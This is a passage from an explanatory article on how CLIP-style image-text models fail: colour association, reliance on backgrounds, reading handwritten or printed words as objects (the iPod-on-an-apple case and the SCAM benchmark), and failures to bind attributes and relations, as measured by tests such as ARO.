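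If this is right, the effect should disappear when the colours are unusual. Yamada and colleagues tested CLIP on generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in the wrong colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. "Lemon" can no longer account for the lemon's colour, so red and green each need their own direction, and "red lemon" and "green lemon" tie in the simplified calculation. CLIP's answers were also close to a tie, with the right colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52%. So CLIP had registered both colours without keeping track of which object had which. This is a failure of binding, which a later section discusses, and association determines which wrong answer it leads to.

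The effect also appeared when CLIP had to name a part of an object, such as the wheel of a car, in rendered scenes with two objects. Yamada and colleagues then examined 100 of CLIP's wrong answers to questions about colour in everyday photographs and judged that about half came from this bias. In one picture with a banana and some black-and-white portraits, CLIP gave the banana's colour as black. A count by eye is rough, but it suggests that the bias matters outside controlled tests.

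To compare models, they defined a score for concept association bias:

$$\text{CAB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share giving the other object's colour} - \text{share giving the right colour} + 1\right)$$

This measure is 0 for a model that always gives the right colour, 1 for a model that always gives the other object's colour, and 0.5 for a model with no preference. BLIP and BLIP-2 are useful for comparison because each can relate an image to a text in three ways. They can compute a contrastive score as CLIP does, process the image and text together to decide whether they match, or generate a caption word by word. OFA learned only by generating its output piece by piece.

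| Model and method | Right colour | Other object's colour | CAB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1% | 93% | 0.96 |
| BLIP, contrastive | 9% | 88% | 0.90 |
| BLIP, matching | 12% | 84% | 0.86 |
| BLIP, captioning | 44% | 47% | 0.52 |
| BLIP-2, contrastive | 14% | 84% | 0.85 |
| BLIP-2, matching | 33% | 63% | 0.65 |
| BLIP-2, captioning | 36% | 56% | 0.60 |
| OFA | 86% | 8% | 0.11 |

Nine CLIP models with image encoders of different sizes scored between 0.86 and 0.96, so a larger encoder did not solve the problem. Yamada and colleagues suggest that it helps to let image and text interact before the model computes a score. The differences within BLIP and BLIP-2 are better evidence for this than the difference between CLIP and OFA, because CLIP and OFA also differ in many other ways.

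To test the suggestion, they added a transformer that processes CLIP's image and text outputs together and trained it to answer questions about photographs. The CAB score fell from 0.96 to 0.37. But on the wrongly coloured fruit, the share of right answers also fell, from 44% to 22%, and most answers were now colours that did not appear in the picture. The system had apparently learned that lemons are yellow, which gives the right answer for ordinary lemons without checking their colour. OFA's good score could partly have the same cause, because the comparison between models used only natural colours.

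### Polar bears on grass

The background can similarly influence which object CLIP names. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* using CounterAnimal, a collection of 13,100 wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, where people share wildlife sightings, removed the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on. A small OpenCLIP model (ViT-B/32) then classified each photograph, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet names. The researchers kept the animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group.

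The model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% of those on grass. It recognised 88% of vultures against the sky but 42% of those in trees, and 57% of dung beetles on earth but 17% of those on a person's hand. Wang and colleagues describe the backgrounds where the model did better as the common ones. That is plausible for most of the animals, but they inferred it from the model's accuracy rather than by counting backgrounds in the training data.

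Because they chose the groups by one model's mistakes, that model was bound to do badly. Its accuracy fell by 30 points from the easy group to the hard one. Three other CLIP models with the same network and different training data lost 22 to 24 points, so some of the 30 was peculiar to the model that did the selecting. Every other CLIP model in the test also lost accuracy:

| Image encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
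|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

In the first three rows, larger models trained on the same two billion pairs had smaller drops. Increasing the training data from 400 million LAION pairs to two billion made little difference, reducing the drop for ViT-L/14 by less than two points. Cleaner data helped much more. A mid-sized model trained on either DataComp-1B or DFN-2B, which are both strictly filtered, did about as well as the far larger ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B.

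### What drives the errors

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the background caused it. A flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, so its shape differs too. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, therefore introduced a measure of which parts of a picture a label depends on, called Cluster-based Concept Importance or CCI. CCI sorts the image encoder's outputs for separate patches into seven clusters, which might correspond to an animal's fur, the snow and the sky. It then blocks one cluster at a time, so that the vector for the whole picture can't collect information from those patches, and computes the match score again. If the original score is $s$ and the score without cluster $k$ is $s_k$, the importance of the cluster is its share of all the drops:

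$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

When CLIP gives a wrong label, a separate program outlines the object in the picture. If the regions that matter most for the wrong label lie mostly outside the outline, the error counts as background-driven. For the remaining errors, the language model GPT-4o judges whether the true and predicted categories look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this to CounterAnimal with a ViT-B/16 model, which mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group were background-driven. These errors affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, an increase that accounts for roughly a tenth of the difference in error rates between the groups. About 60% of the errors were confusions between lookalikes. They conclude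 that accuracy on CounterAnimal is a poor measure of how much CLIP relies on the background.

This probably goes too far in the other direction, because CCI uses the winning label's score and not its lead over the right label. Suppose a picture of a jaguar scores 0.30 with "cheetah", 0.25 from the animal and 0.05 from the background, and 0.29 with "jaguar", 0.27 from the animal and 0.02 from the background. CCI would attribute the error to the animal, which contributes most of the winning score, but "jaguar" would have won without the background. Some of the confusions between lookalikes may be errors of this kind. CCI also separates the regions imperfectly. Agarwal and colleagues first described blocking the patches in every layer, but the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* gives only the last layer, and by then each patch's vector contains information from the rest of the picture.

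A better test keeps the object and changes only its surroundings. Agarwal and colleagues started their benchmark, COVAR, with 50 pictures of each of 33 kinds of object, including zebras, stoves, couches and park benches. An image-editing model placed each pictured object in front of 20 backgrounds, from a living room to a railway track, which gave 33,000 pictures. Further versions of each picture changed the object's size, orientation, position or the angle of view, for a total of 396,000.

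New backgrounds alone reduced the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 model by 24 points on average. Accuracy barely changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (a bird that lives by streams). For objects on railway tracks, the model's top labels on average were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". Bullet trains and freight cars are not among the 33 objects, so those labels were always wrong. The model labelled an elephant on a railway track "African elephant" at its original size and "freight car" when the elephant was smaller.

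Agarwal and colleagues tested eighteen CLIP and SigLIP models and reported background-driven errors as a percentage of each model's total errors. The table converts these to percentages of all pictures, because otherwise a model that makes fewer errors overall can look worse.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven errors | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven errors |
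|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5% | 7.4% | 28.3% | 21.6% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 6.8% | 30.1% | 24.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 10.4% | 24.2% | 38.4% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 6.3% | 27.2% | 22.2% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 5.9% | 32.6% | 20.4% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, WebLI | 64.9% | 7.1% | 36.4% | 25.0% |
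| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 5.5% | 39.3% | 18.5% |

Model size matters less here than on CounterAnimal. With the same training data, the much larger ViT-bigG/14 made as many background-driven errors as ViT-L/14 at the original object size and slightly fewer when objects were smaller. Filtered data helped modestly at ViT-L/14, but the DataComp model with 32-pixel patches, which was also trained on filtered data, did worst in the table. The same kind of model with 16-pixel patches made far fewer background-driven errors, probably because a larger patch is more likely to mix the object with its surroundings.

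### Why training would teach this

The usual explanation of these errors has four steps.

1. Captions name objects, and each kind of object tends to come with certain settings. People post polar bears on snow and write "polar bear".
2. The image encoder can detect the setting. Snow is easy to see and may fill most of the frame.
3. The contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps to pick out the true caption. In a batch that also has captions about a brown bear and a sheep, snow can do that as well as fur can.
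4. Few training pairs correct the habit, because photographs of polar bears on grass are rare.

So the embedding of "polar bear" will lie closer to snowy pictures in general, and snow becomes part of how the model represents the words. The first step in this argument is plausible but largely unmeasured. The fourth needs a qualification, because many snowy photographs have no bear in them and have captions about other things, such as skiing. Training on these pairs lowers the match between snow alone and "polar bear". Snow should therefore end up as supporting evidence that is seldom enough by itself.

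Wang and colleagues proved a version of the argument for a much simpler model, with linear encoders and two labels. Each picture has one feature that depends on the object, with an average of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_o$. Another depends on the background, with an average of $\mu$ or $-\mu$ and a smaller standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The two agree in a fraction $p$ of the training pairs. If $p$ is close to 1, $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma_o^2+2)/2$ and there is enough data, the error rate on pictures with the wrong background is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

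$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_o^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_o^2)^2\sigma_o^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

If $\sigma_o = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ and $p$ is almost 1, then $\kappa$ is −0.4, and the model mislabels at least 66% of the pictures whose background doesn't fit the object, which is worse than guessing. When the background fits, a similar formula gives an accuracy of at least 98%. The theorem assumes a prominent background that almost always agrees with the object, so it shows that a model trained with this loss can fail this way, but gives little information about how often real models do.

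Wang and colleagues also trained CLIP further on pictures of nine kinds of object, each of which appeared on one particular background colour 80% of the time, and then tested it with other colours. Training with the contrastive loss did no better than ordinary training on labels at preventing CLIP from relying on the background. Captions that named the colour as well as the object didn't help either, so more complete captions may not be enough when an object and its setting usually appear together.

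### When context is good evidence

One could object that all this is sensible behaviour. People use context too, and they can often identify a brown smudge on a kitchen counter as bread because of where it is. Probability theory supports them. If $o$ is how the object looks, $b$ is the background, and the two are independent once the object's identity is fixed, then for candidates $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid o,b)}{P(B \mid o,b)} = \frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid B)} \times \frac{P(b \mid A)}{P(b \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

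Suppose that polar bears and sheep are equally common in a collection of photographs, and that snow is 20 times as likely to appear behind a polar bear as behind a sheep. If a white blur in the snow looks slightly more like a sheep, by 1.5 to 1, the snow makes a bear the better guess, at about 13 to 1. If the photograph is sharp and the animal looks like a sheep by 10,000 to 1, the odds still favor a sheep by 500 to 1 despite the snow. Using the background is a mistake when it outweighs an object that is clearly visible.

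The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that 41 people rated how well COVAR's edited pictures preserved the main object, and the average was 4.86 out of 5. Accuracy still fell by 24 points. However, the raters did not have to name the object, and many people would struggle to name a water ouzel even beside a stream. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a fault for couches and elephants than for birds and lizards. Background-driven errors also increase for smaller objects, but this is easier to defend because a small object provides less evidence, and a careful observer would rely more on the surroundings too.

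Another test removes the object and leaves only the cue. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) did this for models trained on ImageNet by collecting pictures that contain a feature often seen with a class, but not the class itself. A model that uses context well should still score pictures of the class higher than these. The test measures how often the model scores a random picture of the class above a random picture of the cue, and 50% would mean it can't tell them apart.

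Neither defence applies to the purple lemon. Someone guessing from what usually goes together would call a lemon yellow, and so would someone looking at it. In the kitchen photograph that CLIP labels an office, the laptop and desk lamp are evidence for an office, but the stove and sink in plain view should outweigh them.

### CLIP's reputation for robustness

Despite these results, CLIP beats ImageNet-trained models by a wide margin on the standard tests of distribution shift, which means a difference between the pictures a model trained on and those it has to label. This advantage could have come simply from seeing similar pictures during training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) checked this by removing from the training data any pictures that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own. Models trained on the rest did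 not do much worse, and still generalised far better than ImageNet models of comparable accuracy.

On CounterAnimal the order is reversed. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet loses 10 points between the easy and hard groups, while OpenAI's CLIP with the same network loses 16.5. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers designed the older tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. CounterAnimal is biased against CLIP instead, because its hard backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model. Each kind of model has learned the coincidences in its own training data and does worse on a test that targets them. ImageNet models also have an advantage on CounterAnimal because they were trained on the same 1,000 categories that the test uses.

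ImageNet-trained models have only a small advantage over CLIP models on the hard photographs when both are equally good on the easy ones. Among models that score about 85% on the easy group, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 reaches 75% on the hard group, and three CLIP models reach between 70% and 73%. Among those that score about 89% on the easy group, the ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt-L reaches 81.5% on the hard group and the DataComp ViT-L/14 reaches 79.9%.

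*From What to How* (2025) looked for internal components of CLIP that contributed more than they should to confident predictions of an ImageNet class. It found over 220 failures, some of them caused by cues that merely accompany the class. But CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling real members of a class from pictures with only a misleading cue, and larger CLIP models were better still. Ambiguous labels and writing in the picture were bigger weaknesses. On NICO, a dataset of photographs that show objects in varied settings, the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports 88% accuracy for CLIP, with large drops for only a few combinations of object and setting. One was cars in water, where accuracy was around 30% and CLIP mistook some of the cars for ships.

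## Reading written words as objects

Writing is another cue that can outweigh an object in plain view. On moving day, a bedroom may contain a box marked KITCHEN. A person reads the word as a label for the box's contents. CLIP's image encoder combines the bed, the box and the word into one vector, and the word can move that vector closer to the one for the text "kitchen", much as a stove would.

The best-known examples come from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). CLIP correctly classified an apple as a Granny Smith, but when Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it, the model chose "iPod" with near certainty. In another picture, dollar signs laid over a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI traces that error to a unit in the network that responds both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. When the researchers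 repeated the dollar-sign test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the signs changed about 7% of the pixels and made "piggy bank" the top label for 36% of the pictures.

### Why training rewards reading

During training, reading the text in an image often helps CLIP find the right caption more than recognising objects does. For example, if a batch contains a hundred book covers captioned with their titles, recognising that an image shows a book still leaves a hundred possible captions, but reading the cover identifies the right one.

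Many web captions repeat the writing in the image. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on the nearly two billion images of LAION-2B, the collection behind many OpenCLIP models. It found writing in 54.6% of them, including posters, advertisements, book covers and presentation slides. A third of all captions repeated at least one word from the image exactly. Among images with writing, the share was 61% by the paper's counts, although the figure in its introduction is over 90%. Of all the words in the captions, 15% also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near matches to allow for the program's misspellings.

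LAION's selection method probably raised these figures. It kept only pairs given a match score of at least 0.28 by OpenAI's CLIP, which could already read words in images. Lin and colleagues painted over the writing to measure its effect on the score. The average for images with writing fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas where other images had text lowered it only to 0.326, so the writing itself accounted for about 0.029. In CC12M, a web collection not filtered with CLIP, 37% of images contain writing, and only 6% of caption words match that writing exactly.

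A difference of 0.029 is enough to change a label. Suppose that without the word on the box, the bedroom photograph scores 0.250 with "bedroom" and 0.235 with "kitchen" (both scores are invented). At a temperature of 0.01, "bedroom" gets 82% of the probability. If the word adds 0.029 to the score for "kitchen", that label gets 80%, even though the bed still fills most of the picture. One word on a box may raise the score by more or less than the average writing in LAION does.

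Repeated captions explain why CLIP learned to read, but the iPod error also requires a link between the written word and the object. The text encoder provides this link because it gives the caption "iPod" the same embedding whether the picture shows the device or only its name. Training moves the embeddings of both kinds of picture towards that of the caption. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) add in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that writing on products and signs often sits next to the thing it names, so the two also occur in the same picture.

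Researchers tested the link between written words and objects using only CLIP's image encoder, by matching ImageNet photographs with pictures of the written class names. CLIP paired 10.6% of the photographs with the right word, where guessing would give 0.1%. Matching the same photographs with text embeddings of the class names gave 56.7%, so a picture of a word is only a weak substitute for the object. CLIP could also match pictures of nonsense strings with the same strings as text, finding the right one among 20,000 in 62% of cases. It can evidently recognise spelling without meaning, so it may be possible to remove one without the other.

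Lin and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on samples of equal size. With 12 million pairs and a ResNet-50 image encoder, the model trained on a random sample reached 36.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 40.9% for a sample with no detected writing and 12.9% for one in which every image had writing. Whether the captions repeated the writing mattered more than the writing itself. In a smaller experiment with three million pairs, a model trained on images with writing whose captions did not repeat it reached 19.3%, close to the 20.4% from a random sample. When every caption word also appeared in the image, accuracy was 1.2%, though those captions were also shorter, which may account for some of the loss.

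### Does CLIP know that it is an apple?

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, objected in 2021 to the claim that CLIP thinks the apple is an iPod. The test made the model complete a phrase like "an image of" with a single ImageNet class. CLIP might represent an apple with a labelled piece of paper on it, but the test couldn't show this because no text in the label set describes both. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the problem had already been solved and linked to demonstrations with better prompts. Shah accepted this and reported, without giving figures, that better prompts significantly reduce the error. He concluded that CLIP does "know" what it is looking at.

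A fuller prompt removes the part of the problem that comes from the label set. If the list includes "an apple with a label that says iPod", that prompt can score higher than "iPod", just as "a desk with a laptop" scored higher than "office" in the earlier example. There is also good evidence that the embedding contains both the object and the written word. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed a false class name on each picture in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear probes on every layer of several OpenCLIP models, one to name the object and one to name the written word. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word probe was correct over 99% of the time.

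But the fuller prompt may score higher simply because it mentions both concepts and so covers more of the picture, as "purple lemon" did. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that CLIP can tell which concept is the object and which is the written word. A stricter test would also offer "an iPod with a label that says apple", but Shah's summary doesn't mention such a comparison. Writing the fuller prompt also requires knowing what text might appear in the picture, and someone sorting ten thousand holiday photographs can't write a prompt for every shop sign in them.

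Prompts also can't explain all of the 2021 results, because the piggy-bank figure of 36% came from a linear probe, which uses no label texts. Hufe and colleagues trained their probes on pictures where the word didn't match the object, so the probes could separate the two. Ordinary pictures give a classifier little signal for learning that distinction.

Branwen also argued that CLIP's ability to read is a strength, and often it is. In a test that Shah describes, Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the correct class name to every test picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 100%. A sign over a bakery is usually accurate, and someone searching for "iPod" may be glad to find a picture of the word. The fault is that CLIP gives writing too much weight when it doesn't match an object that is easy to see.

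### Handwritten notes in real photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with real objects. Nine people used their phones to photograph objects in homes, shops and streets, placing each object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The resulting 1,162 photographs show 660 kinds of object and 206 different words or phrases. A second version of each photograph covers the writing with the colour of the note, and a third replaces the handwriting with a printed font. The rest of the scene stays the same, so any differences in accuracy between the versions must be caused by the writing.

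CLIP had to choose between the object's name and the written word, with both in OpenAI's standard prompt templates. The right answer was therefore always available. Even so, the 99 encoders in the study lost 26 points on average to the handwriting and 36 to the printed words. This selection shows how widely they varied:

| Image encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
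|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

OpenAI's model chose the written word over the object more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. These figures show that a standard prompt like "a photo of a clock" is not enough to fix the problem. They don't estimate the error rate on ordinary photographs, where the writing often fits the scene and the word may not be among the labels.

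Accuracy with the handwritten notes varied widely with training data, from 68% to 92% among OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 models. A model trained on an unfiltered web collection reached 88.7%, while one trained on the same collection after filtering by OpenAI's CLIP scores reached only 71.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' suspicion that such filtering passes on CLIP's habit of reading written words as objects. More training data can also make the problem worse: the model trained on the large version of DataComp reached 80.1%, and the one trained on the extra-large version reached 68.4%. However, some of the more resistant models may just be worse at recognizing text.

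Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and resistance to misleading text. Larger notes had a stronger effect, and models with smaller patches were generally more susceptible, perhaps because they can make out the letters better. But smaller patches reduced errors caused by backgrounds in the DataComp models described earlier, so a change that helps with one kind of misleading cue may hurt with another.

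### What it costs to ignore writing

One remedy is to leave images containing writing out of the training data. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 107 million LAION pairs whose images had no detected writing. When a picture of a word was compared with the same word as text, the model's average match score was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs, and 66.6% for OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion. The smaller dataset probably explains most of this gap, because removing writing raised accuracy with training samples of equal size.

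Training without images that contain writing more clearly harms performance on tasks that need reading. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP on three million pairs, either without writing in the images or sampled at random, and then fine-tuned it to find photographs from captions that mention the text in them. The version trained without writing ranked the right photograph first 31.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the version trained on the random sample. On ordinary COCO captions, the version trained without writing did slightly better, at 50.0% against 48.9%.

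Materzyńska and colleagues instead changed the embeddings of a finished CLIP model. They learned a matrix $W$ that reduces each embedding from 512 numbers to 256, and compared images and texts after applying it:

$$s'(x,t) = \frac{Wu \cdot Wv}{\lVert Wu\rVert\,\lVert Wv\rVert}, \qquad \text{with a penalty on } \lVert I - WW^{\top}\rVert$$

Training moved the embedding of each photograph close to that of a copy with a word printed on it, and moved the copy's embedding away from that of the word. The penalty keeps the rows of $W$ nearly perpendicular to one another and close to length 1, so the matrix mostly discards directions and distorts the rest as little as possible. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten notes, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, it fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, a large loss for a user whose photographs seldom contain misleading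 words. Without the penalty, ImageNet accuracy fell to 12.9%.

Hufe and colleagues avoided most of that loss by finding where the writing enters the embedding. In a Vision Transformer, each layer has several attention heads, components that gather information from some patches more than others and add it to the vector for the whole picture. For each head $h$, they added up the share of its attention that fell on patches with writing:

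$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{writing}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight the head gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$. A few heads in the second half of the network had far higher totals than the rest. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures. When Hufe and colleagues forced the selected heads to attend less to the patches, the probability of the written label fell and that of the object rose, so these heads help cause the error.

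Their method, Dyslexify, stops the heads with the highest totals from adding anything to the vector for the whole picture. It goes through them one at a time and keeps a head switched off only if this improves accuracy on pictures with false words. It stops before ordinary accuracy has dropped by a full point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help. In ViT-B it switched off 8 of 144 heads. Hufe and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a program that detects writing and blurs it before CLIP processes the picture. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the results were:

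| Encoder | False word, original | Heads off | Writing blurred | No added word, original | Heads off | Writing blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% | 84.9% |

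Blurring did better with false words at every size and barely lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. However, it requires an extra program to process every image, and the clean printed fonts in this test are probably easier to detect than handwriting. Switching off heads adds no work once someone has chosen them. It lowered ViT-L's accuracy by 1.7 points on a dataset of aircraft and 1.2 on one of food, and accuracy at recognising written words fell by 8 to 30 points across the models. That would make it a poor choice for an app that sorts receipts or recognises products by their packaging.

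Dyslexify protects only the vector for the whole picture, but many chatbots use the patch outputs, which still contain information about the writing. The LLaVA chatbots that Westerhoff and colleagues tested all use an OpenAI encoder whose match scores identified the object correctly in only 34% of the handwritten-note photographs. LLaVA was right 58% of the time with a language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters and 85% of the time with one of 34 billion. The encoder's patch outputs must therefore have contained enough information to identify many objects that its match scores got wrong. The handwriting lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, by less than three percentage points. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted the notes better did not clearly make LLaVA more robust, and it lowered LLaVA's overall performance.

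## Matching attributes and relations to the right objects

A photograph shows a red mug and a blue plate, with no writing on either and nothing unusual behind them. CLIP can give it high match scores with "mug", "plate", "red" and "blue" and still score "a blue mug and a red plate" as high as the true description. The model has recognised both objects and both colours, but its score doesn't reflect which colour belongs to which object. Matching attributes and roles to the right objects is called binding. In the earlier example of a dog chasing a man, the roles are who chases and who is chased.

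A model that treats a scene or a caption as an unordered set of concepts shows bag-of-words behaviour. The simplest model of this kind gives each word a vector and adds the vectors up:

$$v(\text{red mug, blue plate}) = v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{mug}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{plate}} = v(\text{blue mug, red plate})$$

The two captions get the same embedding, so every picture scores the same with both. Unlike this model, CLIP has a text encoder that reads the words in order and can give the two captions different embeddings. But if that difference doesn't change their match scores with pictures, the result is the same.

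To separate a binding failure from a failure to recognise the objects, a test has to keep the same concepts in the caption and change only their arrangement. Winoground, which Thrush and colleagues published in 2022, was an early test of this kind. Each of its 400 cases has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and image-text models score around chance. Diwan and colleagues argued later that year that many cases also require common sense or world knowledge, or show things that are hard to make out. A low score may therefore have causes other than binding.

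### The ARO tests

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger and more focused test called ARO, for Attribution, Relation and Order. Its attribute test has 28,748 cases and its relation test has 23,937. Both use photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labeled objects, their attributes and their relations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose pairs of objects that each took up at least a quarter of the picture's width and height, and cropped the picture to the smallest box containing both. They then wrote one true caption and one with the attributes or the objects swapped. They left out relations like "next to", because the caption stays true when the objects are swapped.

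The two order tests use captions that people wrote for photographs in COCO and Flickr30k. The model has to pick the original caption from five, four of which have the same words in a different order. The results for a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) were:

| Test | Example of a false caption | Chance | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50% | 62% |
| Spatial relations | "the tree is behind the dog" | 50% | 56% |
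| Verbs | "the grass is eating the horse" | 50% | 61% |
| Word order, COCO | "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene" | 20% | 46% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | as above | 20% | 59% |

The figures for spatial relations and verbs are averages in which every relation counts equally, however few cases it has. CLIP got 90% on "feeding" and 10% on "grazing on", but with only ten cases each, these scores probably mean little. On "wearing", the most common verb with 949 cases, it got 47%, so it scored captions like "the shirt is wearing the man" higher than the correct ones slightly more than half the time. On "on", with 1,684 cases, it got 52%.

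A larger CLIP model did no better. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.6% on attributes and 53.8% on relations for a ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input. BLIP, which can process image and text together, reached 88% on the attribute cases, so a model can get most of them right. BLIP did much worse on verbs, at 56%, and in one example gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

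CLIP picked the original caption more than twice as often as it would have by guessing, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues' conclusion that the models have little or no preference for captions with the words in the right order is too strong for CLIP. CLIP evidently registers some information about word order, but this seldom helps it match attributes and relations to the right objects.

### Why training does not require binding

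Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that training lets a model take a shortcut and ignore how a scene is arranged. The loss only rewards telling a true image-caption pair from the others in its batch, and these seldom differ in arrangement alone. The training data was not deliberately collected to include both a red mug with a blue plate and a blue mug with a red plate, so a model can reach a very low loss without learning which colour goes with which object.

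A rough calculation shows how little the loss would penalise a bag-of-words model. Suppose that the model is otherwise perfect, and that a fraction $q$ of the pairs in a batch have a counterpart with the same concepts arranged differently. The model can't tell a pair from its counterpart, so it gives each of them a share of 50%. Every other pair gets a share close to 100% and contributes almost nothing to the loss:

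$$\mathcal{L} \approx q \log 2 \approx 0.69\,q$$

If, hypothetically, one pair in 10,000 has a counterpart that differs only in arrangement, ignoring arrangement adds only 0.00007 to the loss. Training would create little pressure to use any of the network's capacity to remove that extra loss.

The argument shows that CLIP need not learn binding, not that it doesn't. For the stronger claim, Yuksekgonul and colleagues rely on earlier findings that neural networks tend to settle for simple features when these are enough. They also tested whether simple features are enough for retrieval, the task of finding the caption that belongs to a picture among thousands, which closely resembles CLIP's training. They shuffled the words of every caption, or cut every picture into pieces and rearranged the pieces, and measured how often CLIP still ranked a right caption first:

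| Change | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 78.4% |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0% | 69.0% |
| All words shuffled | 34.1% | 58.7% |
| Picture cut into four columns, shuffled | 41.0% | 69.9% |
| Picture cut into nine pieces, shuffled | 28.4% | 55.9% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call most of the losses marginal, but CLIP lost about a third of its correct first choices on COCO when all the words were shuffled. These losses don't show that CLIP was using the arrangement, because shuffled words are unlike anything in the training data, and cutting a picture into nine pieces also cuts through the objects. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives damages the sentence less, and it lowered CLIP's score by just 8 to 9 points. The experiment does support the part of the argument that needed evidence, that a model can succeed at much of the retrieval task with almost no information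 about arrangement.

### What the embeddings contain and what the score uses

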